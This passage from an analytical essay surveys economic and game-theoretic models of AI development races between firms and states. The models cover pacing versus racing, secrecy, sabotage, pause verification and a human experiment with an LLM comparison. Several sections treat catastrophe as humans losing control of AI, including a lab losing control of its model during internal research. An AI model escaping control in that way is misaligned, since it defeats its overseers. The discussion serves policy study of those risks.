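No value of κ makes racing labs choose to spend half of their computing power on research if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. At 10%, the value of a month is 0.63% at that speed, but labs that ignored the prize would still demand 0.75%. Even without a contest, they would go faster than assumed, so the prize isn't needed to explain their speed. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5%, from the survey discussed earlier, is below this limit, although it doesn't assume a full-speed race.

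The fit also fails if the dangerous period lasts less than about 13 months. A shorter period packs the same danger into fewer months, so each month saved avoids more exposure. At the assumed speed, a month's delay adds 6.4% of hazard from exposure in a nine-month scenario and 2.6% in the 18-month one, while its benefit for safety research stays near 11%. In the nine-month scenario, V peaks when labs use only 16% of their computing power for research and falls beyond that. If its rivals chose 50%, a lab would do better by either almost stopping or racing at full speed, so 50% can't be an equilibrium.

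When the fit fails, the model can't reproduce the assumed speed, and its explanation of that speed no longer applies. Labs may still race, since if κ stays at 0.075, labs in the nine-month scenario put 95% of their computing power, the most they can, into research.

A more worrying result is that labs offset part of any improvement in safety research by going faster. If each month of safety research taught them 25% more, the probability of catastrophe at an unchanged speed would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the probability would fall only to 66%. Labs can also race as fast as possible if safety research becomes much less productive, because delay then does little to reduce the risk. Estimates of what safety work achieves will usually be too high if they hold the firms' speed fixed.

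### Does another firm make the race more dangerous?

In Gan's model, labs hurry more as their number grows, because each bears a smaller share of the hazard it creates and can take the prize from more rivals. The V that each lab demands rises from 5.0% a month with two labs to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. The share of computing power that labs put into research rises from 11% with two labs to 50% with three and 95%, the upper limit, with four.

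*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds almost the opposite. Adding a second firm makes the technology much more dangerous, but adding further firms can make it safer. Polborn's motivating example is the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly set the cutoff for acceptable risk at about three in a million.

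Each firm in this model decides how far to loosen the restraints on its technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone, so the danger depends only on the least careful firm. The other firms would lose customers by being more careful, without making anyone safer. They therefore loosen their restraints to match, and everyone's safety depends on the firm that most wants to win.

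Suppose all N firms are equally careful and one considers loosening its restraints by 1%. Its chance of winning rises in proportion to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 with two firms and 0.09 with ten, because a small improvement seldom decides a contest among many. But its cost doesn't shrink in the same way, since it now sets the danger for everyone and would itself be ruined. Measuring the prize π as a multiple of what a catastrophe would cost a losing firm, the pressure to loosen restraints is proportional to

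(N − 1) × π ÷ (N × (N + π))

| Prize compared with the loss | 2 firms | 3 firms | 5 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth (π = 0.2) | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| Three times (π = 3) | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Two firms are the worst case only if the prize is smaller than the loss. The prize is smaller in the worked case, where a firm stands to win $10bn or lose $50bn, and it should be smaller for almost anyone if the loss is extinction. But Polborn shows that if a slight technical advantage is enough to decide the winner, all firms drop their restraints completely, however little they value winning compared with surviving.

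The two models differ mainly in how much hazard a new firm adds. In his main version, Gan divides a fixed amount of hazard among the labs, so each of four labs creates a quarter of it and has less reason to be careful than each of three. When he gives every lab its own fixed hazard, the contest term takes the same form as Polborn's formula, with the prize measured against B. For his prize of three times B, that term peaks at three labs, and research may slow as more labs join. Overall risk still rises with each added lab in all his calculations, which run from one lab to five, because each new lab is another place where something can go wrong.

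In Polborn's model, a new firm that is at least as careful as the rest adds no danger, because the technology at a given level is either safe for every firm or unsafe for every firm. This assumption suits a flaw shared by all systems of a certain capability. Gan's version with separate hazards suits accidents that depend on what happens inside each lab, such as a mistake in one company's training run. Real systems probably carry both kinds of risk, so the number of firms isn't enough to predict how dangerous the race is.

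The effect of adding a firm also depends on where its resources come from. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues split a fixed pool among more firms, whereas each new lab in Gan's model brings its own computing power. A merger of two labs resembles the first case in reverse, and a company entering with new funding resembles the second. A modeler who uses the wrong case may misjudge the size of the effect, or even its direction.

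### Waiting for the rival to go first

Rivalry can also make firms deploy too late. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that each choose between deploying now and testing for one period first. Deployment shows whether a system is safe, and a firm can withdraw one that turns out to be harmful. The two systems are likely to share flaws because firms build them in similar ways. The firm that deploys first gets a larger market share.

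If the systems are similar enough, a firm can learn about the safety of its own system from a rival's launch, at no cost to itself. In the earlier example of learning through use, a firm whose rival had an identical system would rather let the rival bear the expected $0.4bn cost of trying it out. If both firms reason this way, neither may deploy, even when their combined profits would be higher if both did.

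Choi and colleagues find that the outcome depends on how likely the system is to be unsafe. At fairly low risk, firms deploy too early to get the first-mover advantage. At higher risk, they hold back to learn from each other. At very high risk, neither deploys, which would also maximize their joint profits. A larger first-mover advantage makes premature deployment more likely. So does greater similarity between the systems, because a firm gains more from going first if its rival's system also turns out to be safe.

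Sometimes a firm deploys early only because it expects its rival to. It would then also be an equilibrium for both firms to wait. This differs from the worked case, where each firm wants to deploy regardless of what its rival does.

Like learning through use, this kind of free-riding works only when the harm appears quickly and people survive it. A bank might plausibly let a competitor try out an AI adviser first, but a firm has no such reason to wait when the disaster would destroy both firms or take 20 years to arrive.

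## Letting rivals watch and answer each other

In the worked case, two firms, each with $200bn to lose, deploy now, although both would be better off if they both waited a year. That result assumes each firm chooses once and can't respond to the other. Now suppose each firm can see when the other deploys and then deploy too.

Let the rival follow after a fraction x of the year, and let safety and market position change evenly over the year. Compared with both waiting, the firm that goes first gains $1bn of early profit and 3x billion of expected prize money. Its own early launch adds $1.5bn to its expected loss, and the rival's launch adds 1.5 × (1 − x) billion. In billions of dollars, the firm gains

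1 + 3x − 1.5 − 1.5 × (1 − x) = 4.5x − 2

Going first therefore pays only if the rival takes more than 4/9 of a year, or about five months, to follow. If the rival would follow sooner, each firm does better to keep waiting while the other waits. The threat to follow is believable because, once one firm has deployed, each further month of waiting costs the other about $0.2bn.

The prospect of a quick response does not deter a firm from going first if the firms have too little to lose. If each has $50bn to lose, the gain from going first is 0.25 + 3.375x, which is positive however fast the rival follows.

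### A race in which firms can change speed

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh apply this idea to two firms that can change speed at any moment. Each firm has a *capability*, which measures how advanced its technology is and which it can raise at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). A *safety threshold*, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. If g is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as the capability of a firm at full speed.

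There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both face a hazard of catastrophe, meaning an event that ends both firms' profits for good. The hazard may grow as that firm moves further above the threshold, and pausing there doesn't remove it until safety catches up.

A firm's profit grows at a rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at a rate β when its rival does. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits still grow, at a rate of α − β, if both go at full speed.

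The paper compares two patterns. In *racing*, both firms always develop at full speed. In *pacing*, firms that are level advance to the threshold and then move with it at speed g. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. If one firm is behind, it develops at full speed, and the leader decides when to slow down and let it draw level.

A profit of 1 that grows at some rate forever is worth 1 ÷ (discount rate − growth rate). For two level firms at the threshold, with discount rate r, this gives

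value of pacing = 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))

value of racing = 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + h)

Here h is the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising hazard. Pacing is at least as good as racing if

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that both firms give up by slowing down together. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1 a year, pacing reduces growth from 10% to 5%. Pacing is worthwhile if it removes an effective hazard of at least 5% a year.

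### Preferring restraint and getting it

A firm that slows down alone faces a higher cutoff. It gives up (1 − g)α of growth and gets nothing in return, because its rival keeps advancing. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, this second cutoff is 15% a year. In the first case, strategies depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold, and the two cutoffs divide the possible hazards into three regions.

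| Effective hazard | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing is an equilibrium, and level firms at the threshold can't keep pacing |
| 5% to 15% a year | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 15% a year | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not |

In the low region, if either firm stops pacing and goes at full speed, it faces the same danger as if both were racing and earns at least as much, whatever its rival does. In the high region, a leader at the threshold gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, because there is no danger until the rival catches up.

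In the middle region, the firms face the same coordination problem as the hockey players who went without helmets. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down until its rival draws level, but the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. If the rival had also paced, the same slowdown would have begun a permanently safe path. Pacing is therefore possible when h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), but each firm must also expect the other to pace.

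In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote Google DeepMind executive Demis Hassabis, who seems to describe this situation. In January 2026, an interviewer asked him whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." His answer did not commit him to anything, so it is weak evidence that the industry is in the middle region.

Firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either of them stops pacing. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat is believable, because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can then sustain permanent pacing exactly when it is at least as good as racing.

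Whether firms pause also depends on where they start. This example uses the numbers above with a 15% discount rate and a constant hazard of 10% a year above the threshold. Two firms that are level with each other and already above the threshold will pause if safety can catch up within about 3.2 years. If it would take longer, they race, because by pausing they would lose too much growth and stay in danger for too long.

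Faster safety progress favors pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs go faster when safety research becomes more productive. The predicted effect of better safety research therefore depends on whether firms can respond to each other's restraint.

The 5% cutoff is only an illustration. At the hazards of 1% or 2% a year that Jones used as examples, these firms would race. If racing together raised profits by 50% a year, the lower cutoff would be 25%. The formulas require a discount rate above the growth rate, so they don't suit an industry whose profits keep doubling every year.

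A more serious problem is that both firms in the model know exactly where the safety threshold is. Real companies disagree about whether existing systems are safe, and each has an incentive to place the threshold just above its own system. A firm may therefore believe it is pacing while its rival thinks it is racing. If the rival then carried out its threat, it would start the race that the threat was meant to prevent.

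### When rivals can't see inside the lab

AI companies often have stronger systems in-house than the ones they sell. In another version of the model, rivals see a firm's progress only after a fixed lag, when it deploys the new system. A firm that secretly develops at full speed can build a lead of (1 − g) × lag before its rival responds. With g at 0.5 and a one-year lag, that lead equals six months of full-speed development, and the firm keeps it if the rival then races too.

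Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can last. The table uses the same numbers as before, including the 15% discount rate and a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 5.5% a year | 6 months |
| 6% a year | 1 year |
| 8% a year | 3.1 years |
| 10% a year | 5.8 years |

Secrecy matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. If pacing is less than 5% better, no amount of openness makes firms pace, and if it is at least 15% better, they can pace whatever the lag. Between those levels, firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, work inside the company.

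In this version, a hidden system creates neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it to the public. A real lab can use its strongest model to speed up its own research, and in Gan's scenario the lab may lose control of the model while doing so. The table therefore leaves out a danger from internal use that outside evaluators might catch.

*Racing to Ruin* shows that firms can go too far even when each sees exactly what the other does. In that model, a firm that stops can never restart, and only further development is dangerous. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.2, both firms would do best to stop together when the hazard reaches 10% a year. But if one stops there, the other gains by continuing alone until the hazard reaches 30%. Both therefore continue to 30%. Each stops at that point because it knows the other will see it stop and do the same. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm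 that has slowed down can speed up again, so it can punish a rival that breaks away. An agreement to pace development may therefore be easier to sustain if firms keep the ability to resume.

Partial improvements in visibility can also backfire. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. With little trust, both firms race until a disaster occurs. With a lot of trust, two rational firms will very probably stop. At intermediate levels of trust, both outcomes can be equilibria, and each firm is tempted to stop only after confirming that the other has. Faster detection reduces the loss from waiting for confirmation, so it can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once. That equilibrium returns only when detection becomes fast enough.

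### Does a larger catastrophe deter anyone?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a greater hazard makes restraint easier. But in David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models two states racing to deploy AGI, a larger loss from catastrophe has no effect on when they deploy.

Suppose the winner takes everything. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it, p the probability of catastrophe and L the loss to each side. Then

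payoff from going first = (1 − p) × V − p × L − I

payoff from going second = −p × L

Going first is better by (1 − p) × V − I, because the shared loss p × L cancels out.

With p at 10% and I at $10bn, a state with a rival deploys if AGI is worth more than $11bn. If it had no rival and could stay out, it would deploy only if AGI were worth more than $67bn when L is $500bn, or $567bn when L is $5tn. Tan calls the range between the thresholds with and without a rival, where states deploy at an expected loss, the "suicide region". This region widens as the catastrophe gets larger.

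The argument also applies to *warning shots*, smaller disasters that might frighten rivals into slowing down. In Tan's model, they change nothing unless they lead to new rules, except that they can speed up the race if each side thinks its own system is safer. A state that puts the risk at 10% for its own AGI and 20% for its rival's has an extra $50bn incentive to go first when L is $500bn, and $500bn when L is $5tn.

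The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens if one side holds back. Tan assumes that if one side doesn't go first, its rival deploys at the same moment and at the same risk, so holding back can't prevent the catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that holds back may lead its rival to do the same, which reduces the danger.

A small change to Tan's model shows how much depends on this. Let q be the probability that the rival deploys anyway, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys and both sides get zero. Going first is then better only if

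(1 − p) × V − I > (1 − q) × p × L

If V is $40bn, the left-hand side is $26bn. With a loss of $500bn, a state goes first if it thinks the rival is more than 48% likely to deploy anyway. With a loss of $5tn, that threshold rises to about 95%. A larger catastrophe therefore does deter states, unless the rival is certain to deploy.

Tan makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. A state that refrains from a first strike normally survives, so greater destruction is a stronger deterrent. He also discusses a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

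That is a fair description of the last days before a rival's launch, when it may be too late to change the rival's mind, but it poorly describes a years-long race between companies that follow each other's every release. Even in a race under way, a modeler should estimate q instead of setting it to 1, and q may differ greatly between a rival company and a hostile state.

### Players who copy what works

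In the models so far, firms calculate their best strategy. In *evolutionary* models, players instead tend to copy whoever is earning more, and the modeller works out which strategies spread. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to an AI race with many rounds. In each round a player develops safely or unsafely. Unsafe development is s times as fast but carries a risk of a setback that wipes out the player's earnings. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

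In a short race for a very large prize, the outcome depends on the risk that a player who is always unsafe suffers a setback. If everyone is unsafe, everyone finishes s times as fast, so the players as a group do better being safe only if that risk exceeds 1 − 1/s. When s is 1.5, the threshold is 33%.

Safe play spreads only when the risk is above a higher cutoff. A safe player who races one safe and one unsafe opponent separately wins half a prize in total, by splitting the prize with the safe opponent. An unsafe player wins one and a half prizes against the same opponents, and does so s times as fast. Safe play therefore does better only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, players would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe play takes over.

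These cutoffs stay the same when players copy their opponent's last move, although the threat to respond sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In a winner-take-all race, a player who falls behind in the first round and then only matches its opponent never catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profit rises smoothly with the lead, so a small head start is worth little. How useful it is to watch a rival therefore also depends on how much a small lead is worth.

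The results also suggest that players should sometimes take more risks. Han and colleagues find that in a short race, unsafe development is best for the players as a group when the risk is below 33%. But the group consists only of the racers, so this doesn't show that society would benefit.

### How people play

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar game online. They recruited 471 participants and analyzed data from 338. Each participant acted as a company racing against another participant's company.

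In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also immediately earned a player 2.4 points if the rival chose Safe and 2 if the rival chose Unsafe, whereas choosing Safe earned 1 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

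Only the winner, or both players if they tied, risked a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. A winner who had always played Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. One who had played Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

The table gives a player's expected points when both players stick to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
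|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 90%, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect to earn nearly nine-tenths less than if they had both played Safe. Participants still chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time, compared with 55.8% when the maximum risk was 60% and 64.0% when it was 10%.

Fernández Domingos and Han announced two main predictions before collecting data, and neither held up. People did not play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. Their taste for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand by asking them to choose among six gambles, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people weren't playing as the original model predicted. The difference between this group and the other two is small to moderate, and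 only just statistically significant in the main sample.

The table may partly explain why 60% and 90% produced similar behavior. At both levels, Safe is the better reply to a rival who always plays Safe, and Unsafe to one who always plays Unsafe, so both groups faced the same kind of coordination problem as firms in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. At 10%, Unsafe is always better. This explanation is incomplete because a player can also choose Unsafe once and Safe from then on, which beats an always-safe rival by half a step at little risk.

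An evolutionary model that includes such mixed strategies fits the data poorly when risk is high. With its standard settings, it predicts almost no unsafe play at 90% risk. It comes close to the data only if players have a very weak tendency to copy successful strategies and often choose at random, so the fit does little to explain why people behaved as they did.

### Following the rival's last move

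Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in participants' 2,888 choices from the second round onward. Most clearly, players responded to their rivals. In a simple regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

The link with the rival's last move is less certain than this suggests. In a second analysis, which accounts for some pairs of players being generally more unsafe than others, the estimated effect of the rival's move is less than half as large as in the comparable regression and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

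The evidence on falling behind is weaker, although falling behind gives the paper its title. In the simple regression, players who were *ahead* chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. The expected pattern, in which players who are behind choose Unsafe more often, appears only in a more detailed regression, for rounds after both players chose Safe, and is significant only if that regression also includes the player's first choice. Unsafe moves put players ahead, so a player's position partly reflects earlier choices, and a regression can't fully separate the effect of position from that of earlier choices. A better test would put some players behind at random.

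### From a £2 prize to a firm

The experiment shows that people may respond weakly to a large change in risk, even after passing a test on the rules. This is a problem for models that assume a firm reliably becomes more careful when its expected loss rises. The result also fits research on managers who round small probabilities down to zero, though the probabilities in the experiment were large and shown on the screen.

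The experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. Testing this would require a comparison with participants who played alone or for a smaller prize. Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in every round, so some participants may have chosen it for the immediate points without thinking about the race.

The stakes were also tiny. Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn at most £5 more. Someone might gamble with a few pounds for fun and still be very careful with a company. An executive also has advisers, a board and more time to decide, although larger sums might also strengthen the fear of losing to a rival.

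The largest difference is who bears the risk. In the experiment, a setback hurts only the player who suffers it, and a player who finishes second faces no risk. When the maximum risk is 90%, deliberately staying half a step behind can be safer than winning. But coming second offers no protection in a shared catastrophe. Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's both depend on a loss that falls on everyone, so we can't use the experiment to choose between them. A much better test would wipe out both players' earnings when either has an accident.

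### Language models in the same race

Researchers increasingly use language models as cheap substitutes for human participants. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the models the same game, but first tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, could follow it.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recall the rules | 97.4% |
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
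| Work out the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model could recite the rules but still lose track of who was ahead. Its sequences of moves still looked strategic, but they changed when the researchers supplied the arithmetic or replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with letters. A researcher who saw only the moves might have taken them for a considered response to risk.

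Pham and colleagues also had seven newer models play but didn't give them the full test, so we can't assume the poor scores apply to them. Over the first five rounds, these models chose Unsafe between 17% (GPT-5-nano) and 83% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) of the time, compared with 56% for people. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but its sequences of moves differed from those of people. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk far more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest.

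Instructions had an even larger effect. The researchers told five of these models to play either a very cautious executive or a risk-loving one, and the risk-loving role raised each model's share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A simulated race between AI companies can therefore produce almost any level of caution, depending on the model and the prompt, so matching the human average is poor evidence that the simulation reproduces how people compete.

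## Adding states

A government that deploys a risky system faces few lawsuits. Under the US Federal Tort Claims Act, for example, people can sue the federal government for some kinds of negligence, but not over harm suffered abroad or caused by combat in wartime. A state mainly bears the harm to its own citizens, who pay its taxes and may vote its leaders out. It also considers its security, because it could lose its independence as well as income if a rival gets ahead.

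Suppose a quarter of the $500bn loss in the worked case would fall at home. Waiting a year saves the state 0.75% of $125bn, or $0.94bn, and costs it the $2bn gain from early deployment. The state therefore deploys now, even without a rival. It would wait only if at least 53% of the loss fell at home.

This assumes that the whole $2bn gain stays at home. If three-quarters of the gain also went abroad, the state would give up only $0.5bn by waiting, so it should wait. It is easy to mistakenly apply the home share to the losses but not to the gains, which makes states look more reckless than they are.

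Two such states might not even want a treaty. Suppose each deploys a system a year early, and a disaster in either system would do a quarter of its harm in each country. Each state then gains $2bn while its expected loss rises by $1.88bn, so both are slightly better off. The other half of the harm falls on countries that own neither system, and their combined expected loss rises by $3.75bn.

A government's disregard for foreigners matters less when the risk is extinction. Extinction would kill all of the country's citizens, so even a government that cared only about them would count the full danger to them.

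### When somebody is bound to build AGI

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. Exactly one of them will build AGI. That country receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If at least one accelerates, both lose c, the expected harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

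The table gives a country's expected payoff.

| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country at baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival accelerates, both pay c whatever the country does, so it should accelerate too. If the rival stays at baseline, accelerating pays only if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

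When this holds, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is larger, it is a coordination game, with one equilibrium where both countries stay at baseline and another where both accelerate.

Suppose A is $400bn, B is $100bn and x is 0.2. The left-hand side is then $90bn. If c is $50bn, both countries accelerate and each expects $200bn, although each would expect $250bn if both stayed at baseline. If c is $120bn, neither country gains by accelerating when the other does not.

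The result for an accelerating rival depends on the odd assumption that both countries pay c even if the careful one builds AGI first. If only the winner's system could cause harm, a c above $450bn would make being careful the best choice whatever the rival did.

Abraham and colleagues also let AGI arrive at an unknown time over many rounds, with each country threatening to accelerate for good if the other does. If income before AGI is the same at either pace, the threat works as long as

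c > (chance that AGI arrives in a given round) × (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

If c is $50bn, the countries can stay at baseline unless AGI is more than 56% likely to arrive before the other side can respond.

### If nobody has to build it

Critics of the prisoner's dilemma account assume instead that both countries can decline to build superintelligence, in which case nothing changes. Let W be the value of winning, D the negative value of doom (extinction or a permanent loss of human control) and d the chance that the system causes doom. If the rival stays out, building alone is worth (1 − d) × W − d × |D|, while staying out is worth zero. Staying out is therefore better if

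d > W ÷ (W + |D|)

The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the race is a *stag hunt*, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each should hunt the stag if the other does, and the hare otherwise. Similarly, each country prefers to stay out if its rival does, but to build if its rival builds, because the danger then exists anyway and building at least offers a chance of winning.

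The threshold applies when the rival has stayed out, so it doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose. But how bad losing would be matters a great deal once a country doubts that its rival will stay out. The table shows how likely the rival must be to stay out for a country to do better by staying out too, if winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9 and the countries are evenly matched.

| Chance of doom | Losing is worth −1 | Losing is worth −5 |
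|---|---|---|
| 5% | Builds regardless | Builds regardless |
| 11% | 90% | 96% |
| 20% | 44% | 71% |
| 50% | 11% | 27% |

Just above the threshold, a country has to be almost certain that its rival will hold back before it will do the same, so the race can be a stag hunt and still be hard to stop.

The two accounts differ mainly in how much danger restraint can remove. In an example with the same payoffs, including −1 for losing, AGI carries a 20% chance of doom if either country accelerates and 17% if both build it carefully. If nobody has to build it, restraint can remove the whole 20%, which is above the 10% threshold, so the race is a stag hunt. If somebody is bound to build it, restraint removes only three percentage points, worth 0.27. With x at 0.2, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, worth about 0.5. This gain is larger than the 0.27 from restraint,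 so the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

"Nobody builds it" is more plausible for five years than for fifty. To last, it would have to survive changes of government and cheaper computing, and include third countries. Abraham and colleagues treat AGI as certain, which they list as a simplification.

### How much trust a state needs

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the decisive military advantage that advocates of a race expect from superintelligence is also a reason not to race. A system that could defeat a nuclear power would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. Rivals would have a reason to attack before it was finished, and the few people in charge of it could end democracy at home.

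Their paper also explains why a state might build a system that it thinks could kill everyone. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will build, because 10% is the lower risk. For humanity as a whole, however, American restraint would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 2% (10% of 20%) if the Chinese system were equally hard to control.

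The 20% depends partly on what China expects the United States to do. An agreement that brought it below 10% would reverse the American decision.

Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma, which is another name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, a mutual race 1, racing alone 2, and showing restraint alone 0. (Their printed table appears to swap the last two, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did.) If q is the probability that the rival holds back, a state should hold back too if

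10q ≥ 2q + (1 − q)

This requires q to be at least one-ninth, or 11%. Inspections could therefore miss many violations and still support an agreement. But the 11% depends on the invented value of 10 for mutual restraint. If that value were 3, a state would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival would show restraint.

Inspections can also weaken a state's security. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence, because it would need huge data centers that other states could see. I am less confident that seeing the buildings would be enough, because satellite images can show where a data center is but can't easily show whether it is training a stronger model or serving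 customers.

### What rivals know about each other

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, racing teams usually took more risks when they knew each other's capability. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to that model and find that openness is often safer. A state's performance k is again its capability minus its safety level, but the better performer no longer wins for certain. The first state's chance of winning is

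e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning if m is 6, and a chance above 99% if m is 60.

With open information, states that turn out to be far apart compete less, but states that turn out to be level cut safety to get ahead. If luck matters a lot, even level rivals gain little by cutting safety, so openness reduces the overall risk. In the paper's main example, openness is safer than secrecy when m is below 6 and more dangerous above that.

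States choose less safety when the loser of the race can also cause an accident, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but controls only half of the danger. If the enmity between the states is 0.9 and neither knows its own capability, each chooses 45% less safety when both states' precautions count equally than when only the winner's count. This does not apply if the race is calm enough for both to choose complete safety.

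Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up the race. American planners could not check the claim, so they built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s without setting off a race.

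These cases show that the mechanisms are possible, but they can't test the model because one case was chosen for each combination of secrecy and distance between rivals. The number of missiles a country built also measures how fast it went, not how many precautions it skipped.

### Sabotage

A state can also slow its rival down. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, models the United States and China as players who would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Preemptive strikes and the possibility of AI-enabled "wonder weapons" make the situation less stable. So does repeated play, although it can help in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

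Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that sabotage could promote stability. They propose a system modeled on nuclear deterrence, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance.

To deter a country from breaking away, sabotage that might fail has to do more than cancel that country's gain. In the numerical example with c at $50bn, a country that breaks away from a careful rival gains $40bn. If sabotage would only return both countries to the baseline, breaking away is still worth trying unless the sabotage is certain to work. If it would also destroy $60bn of the country's data centers, it deters a breakaway when its chance of success is above 40%.

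That calculation leaves out retaliation. Katzke and Futerman warn that a state might wrongly expect a cyberattack or a strike on data centers to stay limited. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

### Checking that a rival has stopped

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much monitoring a pause would need. In this scenario, the leader is six months ahead, and the follower gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, those ideas gradually run out, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Catastrophe again means losing control of AI.

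A limit that binds only the leader can backfire. If the leader has no foreign rival, a domestic cap on monthly risk lowers its chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But when a follower is racing it, the same cap raises the chance that either country causes one from 80% to 97%, because the follower catches up when the systems are most dangerous.

Gan then supposes that both countries agree to pause. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival finds out too late and 1 if the rival finds out in time and restarts. Cheating doesn't pay if

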